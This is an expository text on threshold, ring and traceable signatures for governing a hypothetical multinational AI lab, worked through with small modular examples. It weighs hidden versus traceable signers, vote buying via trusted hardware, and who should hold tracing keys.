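A private threshold signature proves that enough members signed and reveals nothing about which ones. Boneh and Komlo's definition requires this to hold even against an observer who has seen many signatures on orders the observer chose.

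The usual starting point is Shamir's method of dividing a key. Suppose Canada, Japan and Germany share a key with a threshold of 2 of 3, with all arithmetic modulo 11. The secret key is 7, and the dealer picks the polynomial *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, whose value at zero is the key. Canada receives *f*(1) = 10, Japan receives *f*(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and Germany receives *f*(3) = 16, which is 5. Canada learns nothing about the key from its share alone, because a line through its point could have any value at zero. For example, a key of 0 with a slope of 10 would also give Canada a share of 10.

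Two points fix the line, so any two members can find its value at zero. Each multiplies its share by a number that depends only on who is in the pair, and they add the results. For members *i* and *j*, the multiplier of member *i* is *j* / (*j* − *i*). Canada and Japan use 2 and −1, and −1 is 10 modulo 11. Canada and Germany use 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so these multipliers become 7 and 5. Japan and Germany use 3 and −2, or 3 and 9. The third column of the table below shows that all three pairs recover the key.

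The members should never actually compute this sum, since whoever rebuilt the key could sign anything alone. Instead, each member can use its share to compute part of the signature. Boldyreva showed how to do this with BLS (named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham), the signature scheme behind her multisignature. In ordinary BLS, a single signer with the secret key *x* hashes the order to a group element *h* and publishes *h*^*x*. In the threshold version, each member raises *h* to the power of its own share and sends the result to the combiner. The combiner raises each contribution to the power of that member's multiplier and multiplies the results together. The exponents add up to *x*, so the product is *h*^*x*, although no computer ever holds *x*.

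The powers of 2 modulo 23 again give a small group, in which exponents are taken modulo 11. If the order hashes to 3, Canada contributes 3^10 = 8, Japan contributes 3^2 = 9 and Germany contributes 3^5 = 13, all modulo 23.

| Pair | Multipliers | Key from the shares (modulo 11) | Signature from the contributions (modulo 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | 2 and 10 | 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40 = 7 | 8^2 × 9^10 = 18 × 18 = 2 |
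| Canada and Germany | 7 and 5 | 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 = 7 | 8^7 × 13^5 = 12 × 4 = 2 |
| Japan and Germany | 3 and 9 | 3 × 2 + 9 × 5 = 51 = 7 | 9^3 × 13^9 = 16 × 3 = 2 |

Every pair produces the signature 2, which is 3^7 modulo 23. A threshold BLS signature depends only on the order and the group's key, so no computer, however powerful, could work out from it which members signed. A verifier checks whether the signature is the same power of *h* as the group's public key is of the base *g*. Boldyreva's scheme needs groups in which this check is easy but forging a signature is hard.

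The dealer in the example knows the whole key, which would be unacceptable in a joint lab. Boldyreva removes the dealer by having the members generate their shares together. Her security theorem assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the members and guarantees that the honest members can still finish a signature, so it covers thresholds only up to 5 of 9. Under a 6-of-9 rule, any four members can block an order, presumably by design, so the lab would need a security proof that doesn't include this guarantee.

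### Threshold Schnorr signatures

The scheme of Connolly and colleagues, known as FROST, adapts Schnorr's signature, which also underlies the accountable multisignature of Micali and colleagues. In FROST, however, the members hold Shamir shares of a single key *s* instead of separate keys. Each signer multiplies its share *sᵢ* by its multiplier *mᵢ* for the current quorum and responds with

*zᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *c* × *mᵢ* × *sᵢ*,

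where *rᵢ* is its random number and *c* is the challenge. When the combiner adds the responses, the shares add up to the group's key, which leaves *z* = *r* + *c* × *s*. The verifier then tests whether g^z = *R* × *Y*^*c*, where *Y* is the group's one public key. A signature by a single person passes exactly the same test.

FROST builds each *rᵢ* from two random numbers. It multiplies the second by a hash of the order and every signer's commitments, then adds the first. This blocks a forgery attack that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr's signature.

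Two FROST signatures on the same order differ because the signers choose new random numbers each time. If they choose honestly, the numbers reveal nothing about the quorum, but a dishonest signer could choose its numbers to leave a mark. If the combiner cooperated by showing it the others' commitments first, the signer could keep drawing new numbers until *R* ended in a pattern it had agreed with a buyer. Matching twenty binary digits would take about a million attempts, which a laptop could easily make. Brandão and Peralta require designers who submit threshold versions of standard signatures to explain whether a participant can bias the signature's value. A lab that wants hidden signers should read that explanation closely, or use BLS, in which a signer has nothing to choose.

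Brandão and Peralta also allow schemes in which the randomness is a fixed function of the order and the quorum. The same six founders would then produce the same signature whenever they signed the same text, but a different six would produce a different one. If a lab renewed a standing order every month with identical wording, outsiders could see when the quorum had changed. Putting a date or serial number in every order prevents this.

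Standards favor hidden signers in another way. Brandão and Peralta require threshold versions of the agency's standard signatures to pass the ordinary verification test, which does not accept a list of signers' names. A lab that builds its controls from standard parts will probably hide its signers unless it chooses to identify them.

### Signatures without a shared key

BLS and FROST both require members to set up a shared key. *Threshold Ring Signatures and Applications to Ad-hoc Groups* (Bresson, Stern and Szydlo, 2002) showed how to hide the signers of a joint statement using only the public keys that the members already had.

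They started from the ring signature, which Rivest, Shamir and Tauman had designed for one signer. Each member has a public function that anyone can compute but only that member can reverse. The signer arranges the members in a circle, starts at its own place with a random number and hashes it together with the message. For every other member in turn, it picks a random number, applies that member's function, mixes the result into the running value and hashes again. Finally, it uses its private key to find the one number that closes the circle at its own place. A verifier can go around the circle to confirm that it closes, but the number that closed it looks as random as the rest. With nine members, someone with unlimited computing power would still have only a one-in-nine chance of guessing the signer.

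Six ring signatures would not prove that six members had signed, because one member could have made them all. To prove that two members signed, Bresson and colleagues split the members into two smaller rings and have one signer close each. A single split would reveal that the signers were in different rings, so they use several splits, chosen so that any two members are apart in at least one. Four splits are enough for nine founders. If the founders are numbered from 0 to 8 in binary, each of the four digits defines a split, and any two founders differ in at least one digit. The signers close both rings of a split that separates them and simulate the other splits. A larger ring then links the splits and proves that at least one is genuine without revealing which. The method extends to more signers but needs many more splits. For a 6-of-9 lab, even the cruder approach of listing all 84 possible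 groups would be feasible.

A threshold ring signature reveals the members' names and the minimum number of signers but hides which members signed. It needs no setup or manager, so six founders could use one to warn the public that the lab had broken its treaty, without asking the other three. The signers can also replace the minimum number with a list of acceptable groups of signers. But if every group on the list included the United States, the signature would reveal that the United States had signed.

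### Who still learns the names

These schemes protect the signers from people who see only the finished signature.

| Signature | What the public learns | Who learns the names during signing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold BLS | Enough members signed | The combiner, and everyone who receives the contributions if members broadcast them as Boldyreva describes |
| FROST | Enough members signed | The combiner and all the signers, who receive a list of participants |
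| Threshold ring signature | At least the stated number of listed members signed | Whoever arranges the signing, since the right split depends on who signs |

It is hard to hide the signers' names from the combiner, because the multipliers in BLS and FROST depend on exactly who took part. Sending contributions through an anonymous relay would not remove the combiner's need for the names. A lab can run FROST without a single coordinator, but the signers would then exchange everything among themselves.

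Encryption would hide the contents of the contributions from technicians who watch the network, but they could still see that Japan's server sent a message at 3 a.m. and Germany's didn't. The lab could solve this by having all nine founders send encrypted messages of the same length at the same hour, with those that did not consent sending dummies. The combiner would remain the weak point. Forethought's plan puts half of the project's data centers in the United States. If American staff ran the combiner there, the U.S. government, which Canada had most reason to fear, would learn Canada's choice even though the public would not. Voting weights, vetoes and public statements could further narrow down who had signed.

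### A contribution as a receipt

Secrecy protects a state against bribery only if the state cannot choose to reveal whether it signed. In Boldyreva's scheme, every member has a public value that the combiner uses to check its contributions. Japan's share in the small example is 2, so its public value is 2^2 = 4. A buyer who receives Japan's contribution of 9 can run the same check, which tests whether raising the hashed order to some power gives 9 and raising the base 2 to that same power gives 4. If the contribution passes, the buyer knows it came from Japan's share and can deliver it directly to the combiner. The finished signature would still not reveal who signed.

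In such a sale, Germany could wait until the order has passed, then compute its contribution for the first time and claim a reward for support it never gave. Anyone who holds Canada's 8 and Japan's 9 can also compute Germany's contribution, 13, by squaring Japan's and dividing by Canada's. A BLS contribution that appears after the order has passed is therefore weak evidence of who signed, and a careful buyer would insist on receiving it beforehand. A dated message in which Japan sends its contribution to the combiner would be better evidence, especially if Japan signed the message with a separate key.

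In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) pointed out that all earlier verifiable secret-ballot protocols let voters keep proof of how they had voted, so votes could be bought or coerced. A protocol is receipt-free if voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. Tuinstra and Benaloh's own scheme later turned out not to be receipt-free. According to *TEEvil* (2019), a paper on leasing digital identities, a system can achieve receipt-freeness by giving voters no confirmation that ties them to a choice or by letting them fake one. Threshold signatures normally do neither, because the combiner must be able to check each contribution. A lab with hidden signers would therefore not have a secret ballot in the sense that the General Assembly's rules intend.

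As Hacking Distributed explains, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) showed that receipt-freeness does not stop every kind of coercion and defined a stronger property, coercion resistance. A system has this property if a coercer cannot tell whether a voter obeyed, even if the coercer demands the voter's key or orders the voter to abstain. In *Complete Knowledge*, Kelkar, Babel and colleagues describe two ways to achieve this. An authority can send voters their keys over a channel that nobody can tap, so that a voter can give a coercer a fake key, or the system can let people vote again after the coercer has left.

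Neither handing over a fake nor voting again works with key shares. A coercer could test a fake share against the member's public value and reject it. Once six contributions have opened the weights, a founder cannot withdraw its consent by voting again.

### Keys bound to a buyer's conditions

A buyer who pays a state to refuse an order faces a harder problem, because a missing contribution doesn't prove that the state refused. Trusted hardware can solve this problem. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor can issue a remote attestation, a signed statement that proves to someone far away which program is running in that area.

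Suppose a company wants Germany to block the release of a rival model. Germany generates its key share inside the sealed area, under a program that signs any order except that release. Without revealing the share, the attestation shows the company that this program controls it and that Germany has no copy elsewhere. The company puts the bribe in escrow, to be paid if the program still controls the share after the vote. Kelkar and colleagues call this encumbrance and warn that it defeats even voting systems designed to resist coercion.

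Germany could still switch off the machine. Kelkar and colleagues note that sealed hardware on its own therefore assures a briber only that the key will be used as agreed or not at all. In an ordinary election this makes the deal worth less to the briber, but under a 6-of-9 threshold an unused share has the same effect as a refusal, so a company that pays for a refusal gets one even if Germany switches off the machine. To buy consent, the company would need a network of sealed machines to keep the share available.

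In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet platform on this principle to show the fragility of the assumption that one person or organization controls each private key. In *Privana*, a page about its own technology, Oasis says it is moving key encumbrance from research into production.

### Vote buying on blockchains

Most of this research concerns decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members hold digital tokens and vote on proposals over a blockchain. Hacking Distributed published working code for buying votes in CarbonVote, a poll that weighted each vote by how much of the currency Ether the voter held. Sellers locked their Ether in an automated contract that was programmed to vote yes and then return the money with a bribe, so buyers and sellers did not have to trust each other.

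Such a contract leaves public traces, so Hacking Distributed also described a "Dark DAO", a cartel that buys votes through sealed hardware. Perhaps nobody, not even its creator, could tell how many members it had or how much money they had pledged. It could wait to act until pledges reached a secret threshold, so failed attempts could stay hidden. In *DAO Decentralization* (2023), Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues later built a working prototype, though they considered the short-term threat limited.

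A secret activation threshold would be especially dangerous in a joint lab. A founder that proposes an illegal release to the others risks being exposed by any of them. With sealed hardware, each founder could privately pledge its share on condition that five others did the same. If only four pledged, nobody would learn that they had been willing.

The evidence applies only partly to governments. It shows that the technique works but doesn't show that states would use it. Small token holders have little reason to refuse a bribe if they think their votes don't matter, whereas each of nine founders has a large stake in the outcome. Public blockchains are also vulnerable because strangers can join at any time with keys they generated themselves. A lab with nine known members could have inspectors watch each member generate its share on approved equipment that never releases it. A member could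 not then move its share into a machine running the buyer's program, but it could still give the buyer control of the approved device.

### Proving that a key is free of conditions

Kelkar and colleagues propose a different defense, called a proof of complete knowledge. An ordinary proof of knowledge shows that someone can compute with a secret, but a sealed machine that restricts its owner could also pass. A proof of complete knowledge shows that the owner can obtain the secret itself and use it for any purpose. Germany could still promise to vote as the company wished, but it would be free to break the promise, and the company would know this.

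They offer two versions. In one, a trusted program hands the key to its owner whenever the owner asks, and the attestation proves that it does so. This assumes nobody can practically run one sealed environment inside another. In the other, the owner must solve a puzzle within a time limit, using cryptocurrency-mining chips. These chips accept only unencrypted inputs, so an owner who watches the inputs can, with high probability, recover the key.

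The mining version requires so many calculations that its designers suggest using old mining machines. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces this burden by forcing the prover to compute the hashes one after another. Detecting a key that several parties control jointly then takes far fewer hashes, and honest members may be able to use standard hardware. A variant that needs a lot of memory protects better against sealed processors.

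These proofs would make bribes for refusal less reliable, but they would not prevent receipts, because a founder with complete control over its share can still compute a contribution and sell it. Kelkar and colleagues treat complete knowledge as necessary for restoring coercion resistance, but say that it is not a full remedy for systems that rely on fake keys. A lab that regularly refreshed its shares would also have to repeat the proofs each time, since a new share could be generated under new conditions.

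The proofs also conflict with good security. A careful government might want its share locked in a device that never reveals it, or that works only when two ministries agree. A lab might want decryption shares in sealed devices that check for a signed order before using them. A proof of complete knowledge would rule out these encumbrances along with the buyer's.

### After a wrongful authorization

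The main drawback of hiding signers is that it makes wrongdoing harder to investigate. If six founders release a model in breach of the treaty, the signature doesn't show which six signed. Each founder belongs to 56 of the 84 possible quorums, so without other evidence an investigator would give each the same two-thirds chance of having signed. A founder could even denounce the release in public and then sign the order, and the signature would not reveal it.

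Theft causes a similar problem. If an attacker forges an order with six stolen shares, the lab cannot tell from the signature which founders' systems the attacker broke into. Refreshing the shares would not stop the attacker, because six shares are enough to rebuild the group's key and a refresh leaves that key unchanged. The lab would have to create a new key and load the matching public key into every controller. Even then, the founders whose systems were breached would not know to fix them, and the attacker could break in again and steal the new shares.

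Supporters of hidden signers can reply that the lab acts as a body and should be held responsible as one. An injured state would claim against the lab, the founders would share the cost, and nobody would need to know who had signed. This would be fair if every founder could have stopped the action. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, though, three founders cannot block a decision the other six support, and they would have to help pay for it without being able to prove they had opposed it.

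## The view that signers should be hidden from the public but traceable

If someone could find out afterwards which six founders had signed a harmful release, the three that opposed it could clear themselves. Supporters of traceable signatures want to allow this while hiding the signers from everyone else. The public would see a valid order without names. If the order broke the treaty or a thief had forged it with stolen key shares, the holder of a tracing key could identify the six members whose shares produced it.

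Boneh and Komlo designed their traceable private signature, TAPS, for organizations that need both privacy and accountability. In one of their examples, a company's trustees jointly control digital assets on a public blockchain, where anyone can see the signature on each transfer. The company wants to hide who approved a transfer and how many trustees must agree, but still be able to identify who approved a fraudulent one. Boneh and Komlo expect such groups to have fewer than about twenty members, a range that includes a lab with nine founders.

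### From group signatures to TAPS

TAPS generalizes the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Their example was an office printer reserved for one department. The printer must check that each job comes from someone in the department, but the company needs to identify the sender only if somebody misuses the printer. In a group signature, a manager gives each member a secret signing key. Any member can sign for the group anonymously, and a separate tracing key can be used to identify the signer if necessary.

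As with ordinary ring signatures, a single founder could produce six group signatures on one order, but a TAPS proves that enough different members signed. It involves the signers, a combiner with a secret key, and a tracer with a secret tracing key.

The scheme has five algorithms. Key generation produces a public key, a signing key for each member, and secret keys for the combiner and the tracer. The parties can run this step together so that each learns only its own key. Each member that consents to an order runs the signing algorithm and sends its contribution to the combiner, who runs the combining algorithm to produce the finished signature. Anyone can run the verification algorithm, which accepts or rejects the signature and reveals nothing else. The tracer runs the tracing algorithm on its secret key, the order and the signature to get the list of signers.

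The combiner knows who signed and could keep a log, but Boneh and Komlo argue that a lab still needs a tracer because a rogue quorum could persuade the combiner to leave its names out of the log, or could delete the entry later. In a TAPS, every valid signature contains the signers' names in encrypted form. The combiner doesn't have to store anything, and the tracing key can stay in a safe until someone needs it.

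### Encrypting an accountable signature

Boneh and Komlo first show how to build a TAPS from any signature that names its signers. The quorum makes the accountable signature as usual. The combiner encrypts it with the tracer's public key and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file contains a valid accountable signature on this order. The proof convinces a verifier without revealing the signature. Without it, a dishonest combiner could encrypt gibberish, and the tracer would discover only after a disaster that there was no signature to trace.

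Finally, the combiner signs the order, the encrypted file and the proof with its own key, and the tracer refuses to open anything the combiner has not signed. Otherwise, someone could take a published signature, slightly alter the encrypted part and ask the tracer to open the result as if it were new. The answer could reveal who signed the original.

This last step lets whoever runs the combiner block any order, even one that all nine founders support, because verifiers also reject a signature without the combiner's approval. Boneh and Komlo do not discuss this political problem. The lab could place copies of the combiner's key in several countries. A leaked copy would not allow anyone to forge an order or frame a founder, but each extra copy would put the signers' privacy at greater risk.

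### The Schnorr version

A general-purpose proof about an encrypted signature takes the combiner a lot of computation, so Boneh and Komlo built a faster version on the Schnorr multisignature. The quorum again produces *R* and *z*, which satisfy g^z = R × (product of the signers' public keys)^c. Here the challenge *c* is a hash of the order, *R* and the group's public key. The hash leaves out the list of signers because verifiers have to compute *c* without knowing who signed.

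The combiner can publish *R*, which is a product of random numbers and contains no information about the quorum. But it has to hide *z*, because anyone who knew *z* could try one possible quorum after another until the two sides of the equation matched. It uses ElGamal encryption. The tracing key is a secret number *d*, and the tracer publishes *D* = g^*d*. The combiner picks a random number *k* and puts two values in the signature:

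A = g^k and B = g^z × D^k.

The tracer raises *A* to the power *d*, which gives D^*k*, and divides *B* by the result to get g^*z*. The tracer then looks for a quorum whose public keys satisfy the equation.

The small group from the earlier examples, with *p* = 23 and *g* = 2, shows how this works. Canada and Japan, whose public keys are 8 and 16, sign an order with *R* = 13, *c* = 3 and *z* = 6, so g^*z* is 18. Let the tracing key be 5, which makes *D* = 2^5 = 9. With *k* = 2, the combiner publishes *A* = 4 and *B* = 18 × 9^2, or 9 modulo 23. The tracer computes 4^5, which is 12. Dividing by 12 modulo 23 means multiplying by 2, so the tracer recovers 9 × 2 = 18. It compares this with the value that each pair of members would have produced:

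| Suspected pair | Product of public keys | R × product^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | 8 × 16 = 13 | 18 |
| Canada and Germany | 8 × 18 = 6 | 2 |
| Japan and Germany | 16 × 18 = 12 | 16 |

Only Canada and Japan match. An outsider can also compute the last column, which depends only on public numbers, but in a group of realistic size they cannot tell which of the values the combiner encrypted.

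Verifiers still need assurance that the encrypted *z* belongs to a real quorum. The combiner assigns each member a hidden digit, 1 if the member signed and 0 if not. The combiner then proves in zero knowledge that each digit is 0 or 1, that the digits add up to the threshold, and that *A* and *B* encrypt a *z* that satisfies the equation for the members whose digit is 1. It signs the result, as in the general construction.

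Because anyone can compute the last column of the table, a dishonest tracer could announce 2 instead of 18 and blame Canada and Germany. None of Boneh and Komlo's five algorithms checks the tracer's announcement. A lab should require the tracer to publish a short proof that it decrypted correctly, which is easy to add to ElGamal encryption. Other designs include such a check. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025), for example, defines a test under which even a corrupt opener, the counterpart of the tracer, cannot produce accepted proofs linking one pseudonym to two different users.

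### What the scheme guarantees

Boneh and Komlo define security through games that an attacker should have almost no chance of winning. In the game that tests accountability, the attacker receives the combiner's key, the tracing key and the signing keys of as many members as it chooses to corrupt. It may also ask honest members to sign orders. It wins if it produces a valid signature that the tracing algorithm fails to trace or attributes to an honest member who never signed that order. A leak of the combiner's and tracer's keys would therefore expose the signers but would not let anyone frame an innocent member.

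The definition doesn't protect a founder that signed the same text in an earlier, abandoned attempt, so the lab should give each attempt its own serial number. As with named signatures, a trace may lead to the victim of a key theft, though the lab at least learns whose systems to repair.

Two other games concern privacy. In one, members of the public choose two possible quorums for each of a series of orders and receive signatures that all come from the first quorums or all from the second. They must be unable to tell which, even if they can have other signatures traced. The scheme also hides the threshold from them, but this does not help a lab whose treaty states the threshold.

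In the other game, all the members pool their signing keys and still cannot work out which quorum signed. This guarantee covers what the members could learn from their keys and the finished signatures, but not what they saw while signing. Boneh and Komlo acknowledge that signers may later recognize a signature they helped to make.

TAPS hides a state that wants to stay hidden, but it isn't receipt-free, which would matter to a founder under pressure. Each signer receives *R* before the combiner finishes the signature, and the same *R* then appears in the published order. If Canada sends *R* to a buyer in advance, the buyer has strong evidence that Canada took part or had help from someone who did. Boneh and Komlo suggest that the combiner could disguise *R* with another random factor, but they leave this for future work. Even then, Canada could show the buyer its messages to the combiner.

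The lab's handling of the tracing key can turn the scheme into either of the two simpler kinds of signature. If the lab publishes the key, anyone can trace every order, and the signatures become fully accountable. They become fully private if the lab destroys or loses the key, because nobody can then trace any order. However, a lab can never prove that it destroyed every copy.

### Signature size and tracing with nine members

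For a group of *n* members, the simpler of Boneh and Komlo's two Schnorr versions produces signatures of *n* + 4 group elements and 2*n* + 5 scalars, which are numbers modulo *q*. With nine founders, a signature has 13 group elements and 23 scalars, not counting the combiner's own signature. At 32 bytes each, they take up 1,152 bytes, three times the size of a bundle of six named signatures. The other version compresses the proof and produces signatures about 40 times shorter in large groups, but a lab with nine founders doesn't need it.

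Boneh and Komlo also describe quorum confirmation, a weaker power than tracing. The key holder names a suspected quorum and learns only whether that exact set of members signed. The signature can be shorter because it no longer has to contain the full list of signers. Requiring investigators to name a suspected quorum would also protect privacy in a large group, but nine founders can form only 84 quorums of six, and a computer can test them all in moments. An auditor who can confirm any suspicion can therefore trace every order. A lab that wanted to limit the auditor would have to restrict the number of queries, for instance by having a court approve each one.

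### Who should hold the tracing key

The simplest arrangement is to give the key to one official, such as the lab's chief auditor, who could respond within hours to a forged order. But the official is a citizen of some country, lives under some government's laws, and could be arrested, bribed or hacked. The founders would also have no way of knowing that someone had used the key.

A court would be harder to influence and could hear the accused states before it opened a signature. The treaty could also require it to publish its reasons. A court would be weaker on speed and on the practical task of keeping a short secret number safe for decades.

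Boneh and Komlo mention that several parties could share the tracing key. If the nine founders split it among themselves, they would need a second threshold for tracing. When exactly six founders sign an order, only three remain. If the tracing threshold is three or lower, those three can always investigate a rogue quorum, but any other three founders can trace orders too. The United States and two close allies could secretly read the names behind every order. If the threshold is four or higher, at least one signer has to help expose its own quorum, so six states that stick together can block the investigation.

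A court could hold part of the tracing key. With ElGamal encryption, the lab can make the key the sum of two numbers, give one to the court and split the other among the founders with a threshold of three. The court and the founders would each compute their part of the decryption, without anyone ever holding the whole key. Three governments could not identify signers out of curiosity unless the court helped them. If six governments were guilty, the other three could still ask the court for help. The arrangement fails if the court refuses a justified request or approves an improper one, but a refusal would at least be visible.

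### When to open a signature

The tracing key's holders also need a rule about when to use it. They could identify a signer only for cause, such as after a court finds that the order probably broke the treaty. This would protect founders whose orders turned out to be lawful. But an ordinary tracing key works on every signature, so the founders would have to trust the holders to follow the rule.

Some group signature schemes can enforce part of this arrangement. In a design that Sakai and colleagues proposed in 2012, the opener, the authority that traces signers, can identify who signed a message only with a token for that message from a second authority, the admitter. Neither authority can trace a signer alone. In *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening*, Watanabe and Emura (2026) defined what it means for the public to be able to check such a token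 and showed that three existing schemes meet the definition. These checks let the admitter show that it produced its tokens honestly. A joint lab could make a court the admitter, but it would first need a version that supports several signers, and the court could still hand over a token in private.

Alternatively, the lab could disclose all signers after a fixed delay, such as ten years. Nobody would have to judge whether an order was suspicious, and ministers would know that they or their successors would eventually have to explain their choices. Publishing a single tracing key would expose the signers of recent orders along with those of old ones, so the lab would have to generate a new key every year and publish each one after the delay. The delay would protect a government from immediate retaliation, though a powerful ally might still retaliate years later. It would also make disclosure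 useless in an emergency, unless the lab could identify signers early for cause.

A third possibility is to open a signature when a founder asks to show what it did. Traceable signatures, which are related to group signatures, let members claim the signatures they made. *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (2025) gives the example of traders who prove they made a past transaction while keeping their other activities private. The Schnorr version of TAPS could support something similar because it encrypts each member's digit under a separate key, which speeds up tracing in larger groups. The tracer could use only the key for Canada's digit to show that Canada did not sign a certain order, without directly revealing anyone else's digit.

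In a group of nine, however, such requests would quickly undo the secrecy. If exactly six founders signed and the other three all proved that they had not, everyone would know which six had signed. Even before then, a founder that declined to clear itself would look guilty. A briber could also make payment conditional on a state requesting an opening, which would prove how the state had voted. The lab could limit this by allowing requests only after a court had found a breach, so that a founder could clear itself of an unlawful order but could not prove how it had voted on a lawful one.

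### Notaries and witnesses

Two extensions of TAPS are meant to reduce the power of the people who run it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, objected that TAPS relies on one honest combiner and one honest tracer, and that nobody else has to approve a trace. In their scheme, DeTAPS, the signers of each order choose a group of notaries. The combiner encrypts the accountable signature so that the tracer needs a partial decryption from each notary to read it. A zero-knowledge proof shows the public that the notaries come from an approved pool, without naming them.

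DeTAPS also replaces the single combiner and single tracer with computers on a consortium blockchain, a shared ledger that only approved organizations can run. The network selects a computer for each task, so an attacker cannot predict which one to target. The selected computer does the work inside a sealed area of an Intel processor, which should keep the computer's owner from seeing the names.

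This leaves the lab trusting the blockchain and the sealed hardware. The hardware is the greater worry because each founder would have unlimited physical access to its own machines. A government that broke into a combiner's sealed area could read the signers' names as the machine assembled an order. The choice of notaries is another weak point, because the proof guarantees only that they belong to the pool. Six founders planning an illegal release would select the notaries least likely to cooperate with an investigation. A lab that used DeTAPS would have to choose the notaries itself or make sure the pool contained too few notaries friendly to the founders to protect a rogue quorum.

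Li and colleagues suggest delaying disclosure, then revealing a batch of quorums together and setting up the system again with a new threshold. They propose this to protect the threshold from the tracer, but revealing quorums in batches would also help a joint lab, because no single state could tell which order had prompted the disclosure.

A follow-up by Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses*, presented HiTAPS, which works without the blockchain and the sealed hardware. The signers secretly designate witnesses, who must endorse any attempt to trace an order to its signers. The combiner posts an encrypted copy for each witness on a public bulletin, with a tag that the witness can recognize. A government that wanted to force a trace would first have to identify the witnesses it needed to pressure. In the prototype,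 combining an order with five signers took 217 milliseconds, and tracing it with five witnesses took 370 milliseconds.

HiTAPS is simpler, but it requires more trust in the combiner. The combiner decrypts both the members' contributions and the list of witnesses, so it knows who signed and who could authorize a trace. If American staff ran the combiner, the US government would also know which witnesses to pressure. The signers again choose who must consent to a trace, so a rogue quorum could protect itself as it could under DeTAPS.

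### Opening in stages

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) divides tracing into two stages. The system is for federated learning, in which participants train a shared AI model without handing over their data. Registered participants submit their updates anonymously. When a public log confirms that a submission broke a rule, a tracing committee opens it just far enough to reveal a stable code, which links faults by the same participant without revealing a name. After a set number of linked faults, a second committee with different members and a separate key can help identify the participant. In tests with committees of nine, in which five members had to cooperate, each stage took less than 4.3 milliseconds of computing.

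A joint lab could adopt the two separate committees but would learn little from the linking stage, because any two quorums overlap and repeated codes would appear even if nobody had done anything wrong. VeilFL also acts on faults that computers can detect, such as submitting twice in one round, whereas people would have to decide whether releasing a model broke a treaty. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on identification depends on honest committee members, who check the log before they help. The calculation would work without this check, and their security analysis does not cover a committee with too many corrupt members.

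### Quantum computers and archived orders

Unlike a threshold BLS signature, a TAPS contains its signers' names in encrypted form. A large quantum computer could calculate the Schnorr version's tracing key from the tracer's public key and decrypt the names in every archived order, including those signed decades earlier. A founder that relied on permanent secrecy would be taking a risk it couldn't later undo.

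Cryptographers have designed a version of TAPS based on lattice problems, which quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Much of the recent work, however, supports either several signers or tracing, but not both. *LoTRS* (Jagganath, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) presents a lattice-based threshold ring signature that supports several signers but has no tracing. *PLATRS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers tracing for a single signer. With 1,024 possible signers, a PLATRS signature is about 107 kilobytes, signing takes about 10 milliseconds and opening takes half a millisecond. These sizes and speeds would be no obstacle for a lab that signs a few orders a week.

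In PLATRS, organizations sign anonymously on a shared ledger, and each signature carries a tag for the event it concerns. If two signatures for one event have different tags, the ledger's program records a conflict and allows a request to open them. The tracing authority then publishes what it decrypted, along with a proof that anyone can check. This public record lets members see how often the authority officially opens signatures. But Zhang and colleagues state that the ledger cannot stop the tracing authority from opening any signature privately, even without a conflict, because the authority holds the decryption key.

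### A tracer that looks in secret

A public record of openings would not show that an official had copied the tracing key for an intelligence service. Kohlweiss and Miers (2015) reject a central key altogether for this reason in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*. They argue that states are willing to compromise hardware, break into systems and coerce individuals, so somebody will eventually extract the key from even the most trustworthy holder. They were writing about government access to private communications, but their argument is more worrying for a joint lab, whose members include some of the world's most capable intelligence services.

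Splitting the key makes theft harder, because a spy must then compromise several holders. Hiding the holders, as HiTAPS tries to do with its witnesses, makes theft harder still. Neither measure helps if the necessary holders cooperate willingly, in which case the founders need at least a way to find out afterwards.

Kohlweiss and Miers designed a signature scheme that makes the tracing authority accountable to users. At regular intervals, the authority gives each user a new key for encrypting the part of the signature that contains the user's identity. The authority can identify the signer when some of these keys are used but not others, and users cannot tell which kind they have. Later, it must reveal how it produced each key, so users learn whether they were traceable during that period. An authority that made a user traceable cannot later prove otherwise. Kohlweiss and Miers expect the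 certainty of detection to deter mass surveillance, so they do not try to prevent abuse.

This would suit a joint lab less well. In the basic version, the authority has to decide whom to trace before they sign, but a lab would usually have no reason to suspect a quorum until its order had caused harm. An extended version can also trace earlier signatures, but it requires a more complicated exchange each time a user renews its key. The risk of being caught would also be a weaker deterrent. A government that spies on millions of people has to worry about being caught again and again, whereas a founder might accept a diplomatic scandal several years later in order to learn the names behind a single order.

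Supporters of traceable signatures can reply that the scheme should be compared with realistic alternatives. With named signatures, every government sees the names without having to steal anything, and with fully private ones, the combiner may still leak them. A government that secretly traced the signers also couldn't easily use what it learned in public, since producing the proof would reveal that it had obtained the key. It could still punish Canada quietly, by delaying a trade agreement or withholding intelligence. If Canada expects this, it may sign as though its name were public, even if nobody ever traces the signatures.

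## The view that states should vote in secret and leave the keys to others

Under every scheme so far, a state that approves an action has to use its key share, and somebody sees the contribution arrive. A lab could avoid this by not giving the states key shares. The states would vote by secret ballot, the lab would announce the result, and other people or a machine would hold the keys and carry out the decision. Nobody could work out a state's vote from an authorization, because no state would take part in one.

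Leaving the keys to others would also let a founder vote no and do nothing further. Under the 6-of-9 rule, a founder that loses a vote may have to use its key share for an action it opposed or else break the treaty. The lab could publish the keyholders' names, which would show who carried out a decision but not who supported it.

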